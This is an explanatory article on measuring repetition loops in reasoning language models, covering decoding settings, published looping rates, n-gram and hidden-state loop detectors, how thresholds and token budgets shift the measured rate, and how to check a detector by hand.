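# Measuring looping in reasoning models: looping rate, reasoning length and accuracy

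## What looping is and why one number does not describe it

Looping is a failure in which a language model repeats the same text without making progress, often until the software running the model cuts the output off. It most affects reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model that loops can generate tens of thousands of tokens without returning an answer. Researchers usually report a looping rate, which is the share of responses that a specified detector marks as containing a loop.

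### How a model produces text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, and the software appends it to the text before the next step.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw at random, and two settings shape the draw. The first, temperature, divides the model's raw scores $u$ by a number $t$ before they become probabilities:

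$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature $t$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other setting, top-p, under the name nucleus sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p, and draws the next token from that set. If a single token's probability already reaches p, that token is always chosen. Model makers usually provide defaults for both settings. The *generation_config.json* settings file for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model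 sets temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95.

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a closing tag, and the text after the tag is the answer. The chain of thought and the answer must together fit within the token budget, the maximum number of tokens in a response. The software stops the response at that limit even if it is unfinished.

### One loop, from a contest problem

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows one loop in enough detail to follow. It occurred when OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B, attempted Problem I-7 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. In the problem, the twelve letters A to L are randomly split into six pairs. Each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words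 are then listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

Under greedy decoding, the model starts sensibly by finding the number of possible pairings. It then explains many times, in varying terms, how a word is formed, which the problem has already stated: the letters are in order from A to Z, the earlier letter comes first, the pair is unordered but the word is not. It moves on, restates the question a few times, and begins on the pairs that include G, which leads it back to how a word is formed. This time the wording becomes fixed, and the model repeats the clause "the word is the same as the pair sorted" without ever moving on. It never makes the useful observation that no pair may have both its letters after G.

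The early stretch is a semantic loop, which repeats the same idea in different words. The ending is a verbatim loop. A rule that searches for long repeated strings will catch the verbatim loop but may well miss the semantic one. Semantic loops seem to typically come before verbatim ones. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped the sentences of looping responses by the model's internal state as it wrote them. The states began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, and exact repetition came later. A text-matching detector therefore probably detects the onset late, after the reasoning has stopped making progress.

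A semantic loop can also repeat a mistake instead of a fact. On Problem I-5 of the same contest, the same student derived a wrong condition, ran into a contradiction, started over and made the same error, several times in a row. Some semantic loops never become word-for-word repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Gemma 4 31B spending thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, at one point writing "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". Some such runs eventually repeat a fixed phrase. Others keep rephrasing until the budget runs out, and the study's detector does not flag those.

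Pipis and colleagues then cut the I-7 response just before the final loop and had both models continue from there, five times each, under greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did, so the text up to that point did not make a loop inevitable. But the teacher's continuations came in two versions that a looping rate would count the same, and only one reached the right answer. The other missed a case and undercounted.

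### Loops, long reasoning, cut-offs and wrong answers

A response may loop, reason at great length while making progress throughout, stop when it hits the token budget, or finish normally with a wrong answer. These four outcomes are easy to confuse, largely because they overlap.

Length is a poor guide to whether a model is looping or reasoning productively. Productive reasoning also backtracks, rechecks and restates, and a hard problem can need a lot of this. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, with greedy decoding and a budget of 32,000 tokens. They count a response as overflowed if it uses the whole budget without writing the tag that closes its reasoning, and so gives no answer. Of the overflowed responses, 94% contained a loop. The share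 was 62% for OLMo3-7B and between 85% and 100% for each of the other models. Among all responses that spent more than half the budget on reasoning, 22% contained no detected loop.

They also report no loop in 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered. But their detector works backwards from the last characters of the reasoning, so it can only find a loop that is still running when the reasoning stops. It would miss a loop that the model escaped before answering. The finding is still good evidence that when long reasoning leads to an answer, the reasoning does not usually end in a loop.

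Whether a response is cut off depends on the budget as well as the model. The hit-limit rate, the share of responses that reach the budget, counts both a model stuck repeating one sentence and a model three steps from a solution. It also includes responses that finished reasoning but ran out of room while writing the answer, which are not overflow. A test of accuracy that checks the final answer gives the same zero to a confident mistake and to a missing answer, though the two need very different remedies.

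A model can also loop after reasoning successfully. Pipis and colleagues read the looping responses of Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, and found that it very often solved the problem, turned to presenting the answer, and then got stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Whether such a response is scored as correct may depend on how the grader extracts the answer.

Studies also define looping differently. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "persistent looping" only for responses that repeat identical content and also fail to end within the budget. It classifies responses that keep returning to similar points in new words separately, as "excessive reflection". Pipis and colleagues count any response in which a long enough string recurs often enough, however the response ends, so a model that repeats itself for two thousand tokens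 and then recovers has looped by their definition but not by Zhang's.

### Repetition before and after reasoning models

Looping is older than reasoning models. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens, and counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced repetitive text 73.66% of the time, compared with 0.36% for top-p sampling at 0.95 and 0.28% for human-written text. Sampling from the full distribution, without truncation, gave the lowest rate, 0.22%, but Holtzman and colleagues judged the text incoherent, so the setting with the least repetition did not produce the best writing.

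They also found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) studied this self-reinforcement in sentences. In one example, greedy decoding places a lunar crater "on the southern edge of the northern highlands" three times in a row. The effect persists in reasoning models. In the I-7 response, the probability of the most likely next token climbs towards 1 once the final loop begins.

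Newer models repeated themselves less, seemingly in large part because of their training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted training texts by how repetitive they were and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each portion. Copies trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The researchers then measured the share of two-word sequences that were repeats in the output of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The share fell from 47.79% to 15.08% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition. It rose to 54.10% when they instead trained the model on instructions built from more repetitive Wikipedia text, so learning to follow instructions was not enough to reduce repetition. Larger models also repeated less, but in the family they tested, the improvement faded beyond 6.7 billion parameters.

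Looping returned with reasoning models, mainly in the form of repeated statements. These models' training texts are full of restating, doubting and starting again, which Pipis and colleagues suggest makes loops more likely. All nine reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature. Duan and colleagues assembled LoopBench, 700 problems of kinds that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi, and counted repeated digits and repeated statements separately. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, repeated statements in 44.86% of responses, compared with 0.76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. The two models' rates for repeated digits were close, at 17.14% and 19.04% respectively.

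Developers know about looping. DeepSeek advises users of its R1 models to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend a temperature of 0.6 to 1.

Most of the detailed measurements, made between late 2025 and November 2026, concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with any settings. Closed models also loop, though apparently less. On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues found looping rates of 4.71% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in thinking mode. Newer models have since replaced both, and these rates may not hold for them.

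### When the looping rate misleads

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has at least three published looping rates. Pipis and colleagues measured 49% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues measured 6.67% on the 2025 problems, using their own detector and what they call a balanced decoding setting, and 62% on LoopBench. These rates could all be correct because they measure different things, and a reader who sees only one learns little about the model.

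A lower looping rate is not necessarily an improvement, because accuracy may fall too. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied DRY, a popular repetition penalty that lowers a token's score more sharply the longer the repeated stretch it would extend. They cite earlier tests in which DRY roughly halved looping. In their own tests, its main component lowered accuracy by between 2.5 and 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems.

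Removing loops does not guarantee that responses finish. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B on 400 prompts and found repetition in 181 of the responses. After they retrained the model to avoid repetition, they found none. But on the 181 prompts that had produced repetition, only 68 of the new responses ended on their own, and the other 113 still hit the token limit. Reasoning can also stay longer than necessary after loops disappear. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop but still write much more than their teacher.

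Loosening the definition of a loop can also raise the looping rate, with no change in the model. Pipis and colleagues normally count a response as looping if a run of 30 tokens or words occurs at least 20 times, which gives OpenThinker3-1.5B a looping rate of 30% under greedy decoding. When they relaxed the rule to a run of 10 occurring 10 times, that rate rose to 84%, and the teacher model's rose from 4% to 49%. They read the responses that only the looser rule had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that had good reason to repeat an algebraic expression many times.

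The budget has a similar effect because a loop must run for some time before it counts. Under the stricter rule, measured in tokens, a loop with a period (the length of the repeated unit) of 100 tokens must continue for about 1,930 tokens after its onset. If it begins at token 29,000 of a 30,000-token budget, the response is recorded as cut off but not looping. With a 40,000-token budget, the same loop would count. A tester who raises the budget may therefore see the looping rate rise while the hit-limit rate falls, because other responses now have room to finish.

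## Detecting a loop: rules, thresholds and checks

A loop detector is a rule for deciding whether a response contains a loop. To write one, a researcher has to choose how long the repeated text must be, how many copies are enough, which part of the response to search and whether the copies must match exactly. Researchers make these choices differently, largely because some only count loops, while others interrupt them or collect them as training material.

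### Rules that match text

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive tokens or words, occurs at least 20 times. The copies may lie anywhere in the response, but they must match exactly. If each pass through a loop changes one word, such as a step number, the rule detects the loop only if at least 30 unchanged tokens lie between the changes. For ordinary instruction-following models, which write shorter responses, they lowered the required count to 10, so they measured looping rates for reasoning models and ordinary models by slightly different rules.

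In their King's College London study of programming tasks, Twist and colleagues look for loops by working backwards from the end of the chain of thought. Their detector takes the last 64 characters and finds the nearest earlier occurrence of the same string. The distance between the two occurrences is the candidate period. The detector then steps back through the text, comparing each character with the one a period earlier, until a pair differs. The response counts as looping if the matching stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three complete cycles.

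This rule requires only three cycles, so it can detect a loop that repeats a whole paragraph or page much sooner than the 30-gram rule can. It can fail if the last 64 characters occur twice within one unit of the loop, because the candidate period is then too short and the comparison stops almost immediately. Twist and colleagues warn that their detector may miss semantic loops and shorter verbatim ones.

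Other detectors have to work while the model is still writing. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, here as few as two. Their rule flags a loop when any 20-gram occurs at least four times in the latest 1,024 tokens, and the software then stops the model. If the model gave an answer in the expected format before the loop, the software keeps it. Otherwise, the full-precision model attempts the problem from the beginning.

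They compared this rule with a detector triggered by signs of uncertainty, such as the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 2-bit Qwen3-32B scored 65% on its own, 69% with the uncertainty detector and 73% with the repetition rule. This is evidence that the rule is useful, but it only weakly supports the rule's accuracy, because a false alarm before any answer has appeared sends the problem to a model that scores 93%, which could easily raise the total.

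Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more sensitive rule, which flags a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. Read literally, the rule would flag four copies of a 15-character phrase. Because the aim is to retrain the model, the method also has to find where the loop begins. It picks out the first token of the first repeat, and training teaches the model to prefer other tokens at that one position.

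Hesitation words alone would probably make a poor loop detector. In loops collected from an early version of one of the company's models, the most common first token was "the", which began 11.4% of them. "Alternatively" began 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%.

Van Strien's test for text-recognition models, which transcribe images of pages, measures how well the end of the output compresses instead of searching for a repeated string. A general-purpose compressor replaces repeated text with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a looping passage shrinks far more than ordinary prose. The tester doesn't have to choose an n-gram length or a period, and small differences between copies have little effect on the result. But tables, code and long runs of digits also compress well, so the tester would have to set the threshold from normal outputs of the same kind.

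Exact matching misses some loops. Lazaridis and colleagues needed two rules because Google's Gemma 4 models fail in two ways when they write long lists. In a tight loop, as the study calls it, a phrase repeats word for word. The first rule flags a response that ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. In a list collapse, the numbering continues but the entries stop changing. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the small model Gemma 4 E2B got most of the first 47 right and then repeated "Volans" for the remaining 41. The number changes on every line, so no long run of tokens repeats exactly. The second rule therefore removes the list numbers, ignores capitalization and spacing, and flags four identical lines in a row.

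Repeated digits don't always indicate a loop, because a correct answer may itself repeat. The decimal expansion of 1/7, for example, repeats the digits 142857 forever. Duan and colleagues capped the precision that their LoopBench problems require at 500 digits, and they flag a repeating run of digits only if it is longer than 500 tokens. This threshold is the best justified in any of these studies, because it is based on the longest repetition that a correct answer could need. For repeated statements, they count whole sentences instead of tokens.

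A loop detector can also require that the response use up the token budget, as Zhang and colleagues do for their "persistent looping" label. This requirement can lower the measured looping rate even when the budget is large. With a 32,000-token budget and a temperature of 0.6, Alimaskina and colleagues found that a 2-bit Qwen3-32B looped in 18.0% of responses and reached the limit in 13.2%, so at least 4.8% of responses contained a flagged loop but ended on their own. Under the stricter label, the looping rate could be no higher than 13.2%. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B reached the limit more often (93.4%) than it looped (90.2%), so at least 3.2% of its responses ran out of tokens without a flagged loop.

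Some evaluations use a detector only to save computing time. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose which human language to reason in, and stopped any response that began to repeat itself. Looping responses then no longer reach the budget, the average length falls, and a false alarm can cut off a response that would have been correct. To measure looping, testers should let responses run and apply the detector afterwards.

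### Which loops the 30-gram rule can detect

A detector that requires many copies cannot detect a loop that runs out of room first. Suppose that a loop begins at token $s$, that its unit is $P$ tokens long, and that it repeats exactly until the budget of $B$ tokens cuts it off. The 30-gram that begins at $s$ occurs again at $s + P$, at $s + 2P$ and so on. Its twentieth copy begins at $s + 19P$ and takes up another 30 tokens. The rule flags the loop only if

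$$s + 19P + 30 \le B$$

For an n-gram of length $n$ that must occur $k$ times, the condition is $s + (k-1)P + n \le B$.

Pipis and colleagues used a budget of 30,000 tokens. Even if a loop begins at the very first token, its period can be at most 29,970 divided by 19, or about 1,577 tokens. The rule will never count a loop with a longer period. Most loops begin later, and the limit falls accordingly:

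| Onset (token) | Longest period the rule can detect (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,577 |
| 10,000 | 1,051 |
| 20,000 | 524 |
| 25,000 | 261 |

Reasoning models sometimes restart a whole solution, so a loop could have a repeating unit as long as 1,000 tokens. If a model began to repeat a 1,000-token attempt word for word at token 12,000, the rule would not flag it until token 31,030. The software would cut the model off before then, after about 18 copies, so the rule would miss a loop that a reader would recognize at once.

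The formula also explains why the rule requires fewer copies for ordinary models. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, had a budget of only about 3,000 tokens. With that budget, the rule can detect periods of up to 330 tokens if it requires 10 copies, but only up to 156 if it requires 20.

Measuring n-grams in words instead of tokens changes only the last term, because the copies are just as far apart in the text. Whether overlapping copies count matters more. A repeated five-token unit produces a new copy of the same 30-gram every five tokens, so the twentieth copy is complete after 125 tokens. Python's built-in function for counting substrings skips overlapping copies, so with that function the same loop would have to run for 600 tokens. Two testers who both report "a 30-gram at least 20 times" could therefore disagree about short loops.

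Similar arithmetic applies to the other rules. The table gives the longest period each can detect and how long a loop with a 100-token period must run before the rule flags it. The figures for Twist and colleagues' rule use an assumed ratio of about four characters per token.

| Rule | Longest detectable period | Length needed for a 100-token period |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues: a 30-gram 20 times | 1,577 tokens, with a budget of 30,000 | 1,930 tokens |
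| Twist and colleagues: 2,000 characters and three cycles | a third of the chain of thought | about 500 tokens |
| Alimaskina and colleagues: a 20-gram four times in 1,024 tokens | 334 tokens | 320 tokens |
| Liquid AI: four copies over 60 characters | no stated limit | about 400 tokens |
| Lazaridis and colleagues: three copies of 5 to 40 tokens | 40 tokens | never flagged |

No rule is the most sensitive in every case. The 1,024-token window flags a loop with a period of 100 tokens in one-sixth as many tokens as the 30-gram rule takes. But it never flags a loop with a period of 400 tokens, which the 30-gram rule flags after 7,630 tokens.

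### What happens when the thresholds move

Pipis and colleagues recomputed their looping rates under greedy decoding with other values of $n$ and $k$. The table combines their two sets of results as percentages. Its columns are labelled $(n,k)$, and their usual rule is (30,20). They tried the 10-gram settings on six of the nine models.

| Model | (10,10) | (10,20) | (20,20) | (30,20) | (40,20) | (30,30) | (10,40) | (30,60) |
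|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 75 | 77 | 72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74 | 58 | 51 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 52 | 41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 47 | 40 | 37 | 36 | 33 | 41 | 22 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84 | 59 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 38 | 27 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72 | 37 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 49 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | – | – | 56 | 54 | 53 | 51 | – | 41 |
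| Phi-4-reasoning | – | – | 46 | 43 | 42 | 42 | – | 41 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | – | – | 49 | 45 | 44 | 44 | – | 42 |

Varying the n-gram length between 20 and 40 has little effect on the looping rate. With the repetition count held at 20, no model's rate changes by more than five percentage points.

Raising the required number of copies, $k$, affects some models much more than others. When $k$ goes from 20 to 60, the looping rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B drops from 37% to 22%, while the rate for Phi-4-reasoning drops only from 43% to 41%. At 60 copies, the longest detectable period is 507 tokens for a loop that begins at once and 338 for one that begins at token 10,000. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B seems to produce many loops that have long units or begin late, which would explain its larger drop. Phi-4-reasoning often repeats a single short line, so many more copies fit into the same space. A very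 strict rule therefore undercounts looping in models whose loops are long.

Changing $k$ can change which of two models loops more. At $(n,k) = (30,20)$, the looping rate is 37% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 30% for OpenThinker3-1.5B. At (30,60), the rates are 22% and 27%. Pipis and colleagues write that the ordering of the models stays the same when they vary $n$ or $k$ around the usual rule, which is true within each family but not for every pair of models.

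Loosening the rule from (30,20) to (10,10) causes a different problem, because nearly all the responses it adds are the false alarms described earlier. Any response that meets (30,20) already meets (10,10), since the first ten tokens of a repeated 30-gram repeat just as often.

The false alarm rate also differs between models. The looser rule flags 47% of the QwQ-32B responses that the usual rule does not flag, compared with 77% for OpenThinker3-1.5B. One reason may be that the smaller model writes more, which gives any short phrase more chances to recur ten times. Because a fixed count does not adjust for length, a loose threshold may partly measure how much a model writes.

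Short n-grams can still be evidence of a loop if the rule requires enough copies. At (10,40), the rates differ from those of the usual rule by at most eight points.

### Two detectors on the same outputs

Lazaridis and colleagues checked their own detector on 81 outputs selected from their experiments, including some it had flagged and some it had passed. Reviewers saw the text and the definitions but not the detector's verdicts. The initial judgments agreed on 69 outputs, and a third settled the other 12. The final labels were 44 repetitive and 37 normal. The researchers then scored Liquid AI's detector against the same labels.

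| Detector | Loops found | Loops missed | False alarms | Normal outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 36 | 8 | 5 | 32 |
| Liquid AI | 26 | 18 | 1 | 36 |

Four of the five false alarms came from the list-collapse rule. The clean-up emptied lines that contained only formatting, and the rule treated several empty lines in a row as identical. The fifth was a long run of separator characters, which Liquid AI's detector also wrongly flagged. All eight missed loops repeated long blocks of text that exceeded the 40-token limit or varied slightly between copies. Liquid AI's rule missed 18 loops, 12 of which were list collapses, even though the rule looks lenient.

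The order reversed on another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Of the 400 responses discussed earlier, which answered prompts that Liquid AI uses to provoke loops, Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 (45%) and the researchers' own flagged 74 (19%). Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so it is unclear which looping rate is closer to the truth. Long repeated units may explain much of the difference, since the tight-loop rule ignores any unit longer than 40 tokens. A detector that finds most loops in one model's list-writing may find few in another model's reasoning.

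### Semantic loops and early warning

No rule so far would reliably catch a semantic loop. Detecting one means judging whether the reasoning is making progress, which is harder than comparing strings.

Pipis and colleagues tested for progress directly on the AIME letter-pairing problem. They sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, and 50 from its teacher, QwQ-32B, all starting just before the final loop. They then used GPT-5 to mark each continuation that contained at least one item from a list of the key insights the problem requires. Of the continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 marked one from the student and 34 from the teacher. The student was evidently stuck, whether or not its wording repeated. The test is convincing for a single problem, but running it on a whole benchmark would take a lot of work because someone has to write a list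 of insights for every problem.

Duan and colleagues instead used the model's hidden states to group the sentences of a looping response. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that a layer of the model produces to represent the text so far. The researchers averaged the final layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. Many sentences in the clusters that keep recurring express doubt, with openings such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe".

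If the meaning starts to circle before the words do, a detector could raise the alarm early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B it was right 99.8% of the time on statement loops, but recognising a loop that has already set in is the easy part. To predict one, they ran the classifier on every sentence as the model wrote it. Sentence $i$, with average hidden state $h_i$, gets the score

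$$x_i = w^\top h_i + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights the classifier has learned. A higher score means that the sentence looks more like part of a loop. Single scores jump about, so they added them up with a standard method for spotting a lasting change in a noisy series, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + (x_i - r))$$

Here $r$ is the average score in responses that do not loop. Ordinary sentences score around $r$, so the sum stays near zero, while a run of higher-scoring sentences raises it. The detector raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold $h$ for $p$ sentences in a row. The researchers set $h$ at one to two times the highest sum they observed in a separate set of normal responses.

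For example, let $r$ be −0.5, $h$ be 2.5 and $p$ be 3, and suppose eight sentences score −0.6, −0.4, 0.3, −0.7, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The sums are 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7, 1.7, 3.0, 4.4 and 5.6. The single high score at the third sentence does not trigger the alarm. The sum passes the threshold at the sixth sentence, and the alarm sounds at the eighth, which is the third in a row above the threshold.

They tested the method on eight models under greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal LoopBench responses per model. It raised an alarm before the verbatim loop began in 64% to 76% of the looping responses. These warnings came an average of 37 to 51 sentences before the loop, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the normal responses. Without the requirement that the sum stay high for several sentences, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms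 rose to 40% to 62%.

These results support the claim that semantic circling tends to come before the loop, but they are less encouraging for using the method as a detector. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it caught 74% of loops, with false alarms in 24% of normal responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses looped, the method would correctly warn of 37 and wrongly warn of 228, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. The 74% may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because any alarm before the loop counts as a success, however early it comes. Since about a quarter of normal responses trigger an alarm, some looping responses probably trigger one by chance too.

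Zhang and colleagues took a related approach using attention, the weights a model places on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. They trained a classifier to sort responses into four states: answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much and looping persistently. The third state is close to a semantic loop. Across five models, the classifier labelled an average of 89.8% of cases correctly. However, one of its three inputs is the length of the response so far, so it may partly have learned that long responses are more likely to involve too much reflection or looping.

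Both methods need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on closed models. For those, the practical options are a human reader or another language model. In the check by Lazaridis and colleagues, a fresh instance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same 81 texts without seeing any other labels and agreed with the human verdict on 75. This is promising, but the reviewers were looking for repeated phrases and list entries, and agreement could well be lower on whether an argument is going in circles.

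### Checking a detector by hand

Since a detector's errors vary with the model and the task, anyone who reports a looping rate should check the detector on some of the responses they collected. The check begins with a written definition of a loop, which should specify whether loops that the model escapes and collapsed lists count, and how much restating makes a semantic loop. Two people then label the same responses without seeing the detector's results, and a third settles their disagreements.

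A tester can sort the responses into three piles: those the detector flagged, those it passed that reached the token budget, and those it passed that finished. The tester then reads a random sample from each pile and scales the results up to the size of that pile. This is more efficient than picking responses entirely at random, because missed loops are usually rare among the many responses that end normally.

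Take an invented example of 1,200 responses, of which the detector flags 240, a looping rate of 20%.

| Pile | Responses | Read by hand | Loops among those read | Estimated loops in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 80 | 68 (85%) | 204 |
| Passed, reached the budget | 60 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 |
| Passed, finished | 900 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 18 |
| Total | 1,200 | 240 | | 252 |

The corrected looping rate is 252 out of 1,200, or 21%. It is close to the original figure only because the detector's errors, about 36 false alarms and about 48 missed loops, happen to mostly cancel. On a model that loops in longer units, the detector might miss many more loops without raising more false alarms, which would make a comparison between the two models unfair.

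The estimate is least certain for the responses that finished normally. Two loops in a sample of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7%, or between 2 and 63 loops among all 900. Any extra reading time should therefore go to these responses, even though most of them won't contain a loop.

If the labelled responses come from an earlier study instead, the tester has to use the detector's error rates from that study. Let $q$ be the share of responses that the detector flags, $d$ the share of real loops that it catches, and $f$ the share of normal responses that it flags by mistake. The corrected rate is then

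$$\frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

This works only if $d$ and $f$ are the same in both sets of responses, which is a strong assumption. The (10,10) rule flags about 77% of the OpenThinker3-1.5B responses that have no loop under the usual rule. It flags 49% of QwQ-32B responses, so applying the 77% error rate to that model would give a looping rate below zero.

A similar problem affects the 81 labelled outputs of Lazaridis and colleagues, who chose them to include many difficult cases and warn against using them to estimate how common loops are. Their detector passed 40 of these outputs but missed loops in 8 of the 40, or 20%. In a separate test of the unmodified Gemma models, the detector flagged 46 of 384 responses, or 12%. Applying the 20% to that test would raise its looping rate to about 28%. If the detector had missed loops in only 2% of the responses it passed there, the corrected rate would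 stay at about 12%.

Reporting the looping rate at two thresholds, such as the usual (30,20) rule and the stricter (30,60), takes less time than hand-checking and shows how much the result depends on the threshold. If the two rates are close, most of the loops are long runs of many copies, and the exact threshold matters little. If they are far apart, the result depends on loops that had no room to reach the stricter threshold. The rates for OpenThinker3-1.5B are close, at 30% and 27%, while those for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are far apart, at 37% and 22%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has the higher rate under the usual rule but the lower rate under the stricter one, so the looping rates do not settle which model loops more.

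## Running the measurement: problems, repeats and error bars

Anyone measuring a looping rate has to choose the problems, the number of responses to each, and the settings to hold fixed. The study by Pipis and colleagues is a good example. They used the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. For each reasoning model, they varied only the temperature, collecting 20 responses to every problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. That makes 1,200 responses per temperature and 7,200 per model. Every response had a budget of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They kept each model's published defaults for top-p and top-k (which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens).

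They then ran a smaller check outside mathematics, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two families of models answered each question four times at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Again, smaller models looped more than larger ones, and student models looped more than their teacher.

### How the choice of problems sets the rate

Models tend to loop more on problems they often get wrong. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each AIME exam by a model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then pooled the five easiest from each exam into an easy set of 20 and the five hardest into a hard set of 20. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Its overall rate was 30%, which implies a rate of about 26% on the 20 problems in between. Most of the other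 models also looped more on the hard problems, but the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy ones.

Ranking problems by accuracy at temperature 0.8 avoids a circular result. Looping responses often never reach an answer, so ranking by greedy accuracy would have automatically put many of the problems where the model looped in the hard set. Each model has its own ranking, so the hard set may differ between models.

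A tester could therefore move this model's looping rate anywhere between 13% and 51% by choosing which of the same 60 problems to include. Prompts that ask for long lists can also change the rate. Lazaridis and colleagues found that Gemma 4 E2B looped in seven of eight runs when asked to list the constellations with its reasoning mode off. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, Gemma 4 31B looped in five of eight runs with reasoning on and in none with it off.

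LoopBench, a problem set Duan and colleagues built to provoke loops, shows how much the choice of problems can raise the looping rate. They had GPT-5 write 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve arithmetic to hundreds of digits (square roots, long division and Newton's method). The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, circles of truth-tellers and liars, puzzles about what each person in a group can deduce, and shortest paths through a grid. They removed problems that a model could answer from memory and kept those that need many steps, typically more than 100. They also instruct the model, in the system prompt, to write out every step, which probably encourages repetitive text by itself.

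The table shows looping rates at a temperature of 0.6, with a top-p of 0.9, a top-k of 15 and a repetition penalty of 1.1. The researchers sampled 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions.

| Model | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | SuperGPQA (200) | LoopBench (700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67% | 7.50% | 62.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.67% | 4.50% | 50.00% |
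| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.00% | 2.50% | 41.43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3.33% | 3.00% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 1.00% | 30.72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.00% | 0.50% | 30.06% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.43% |

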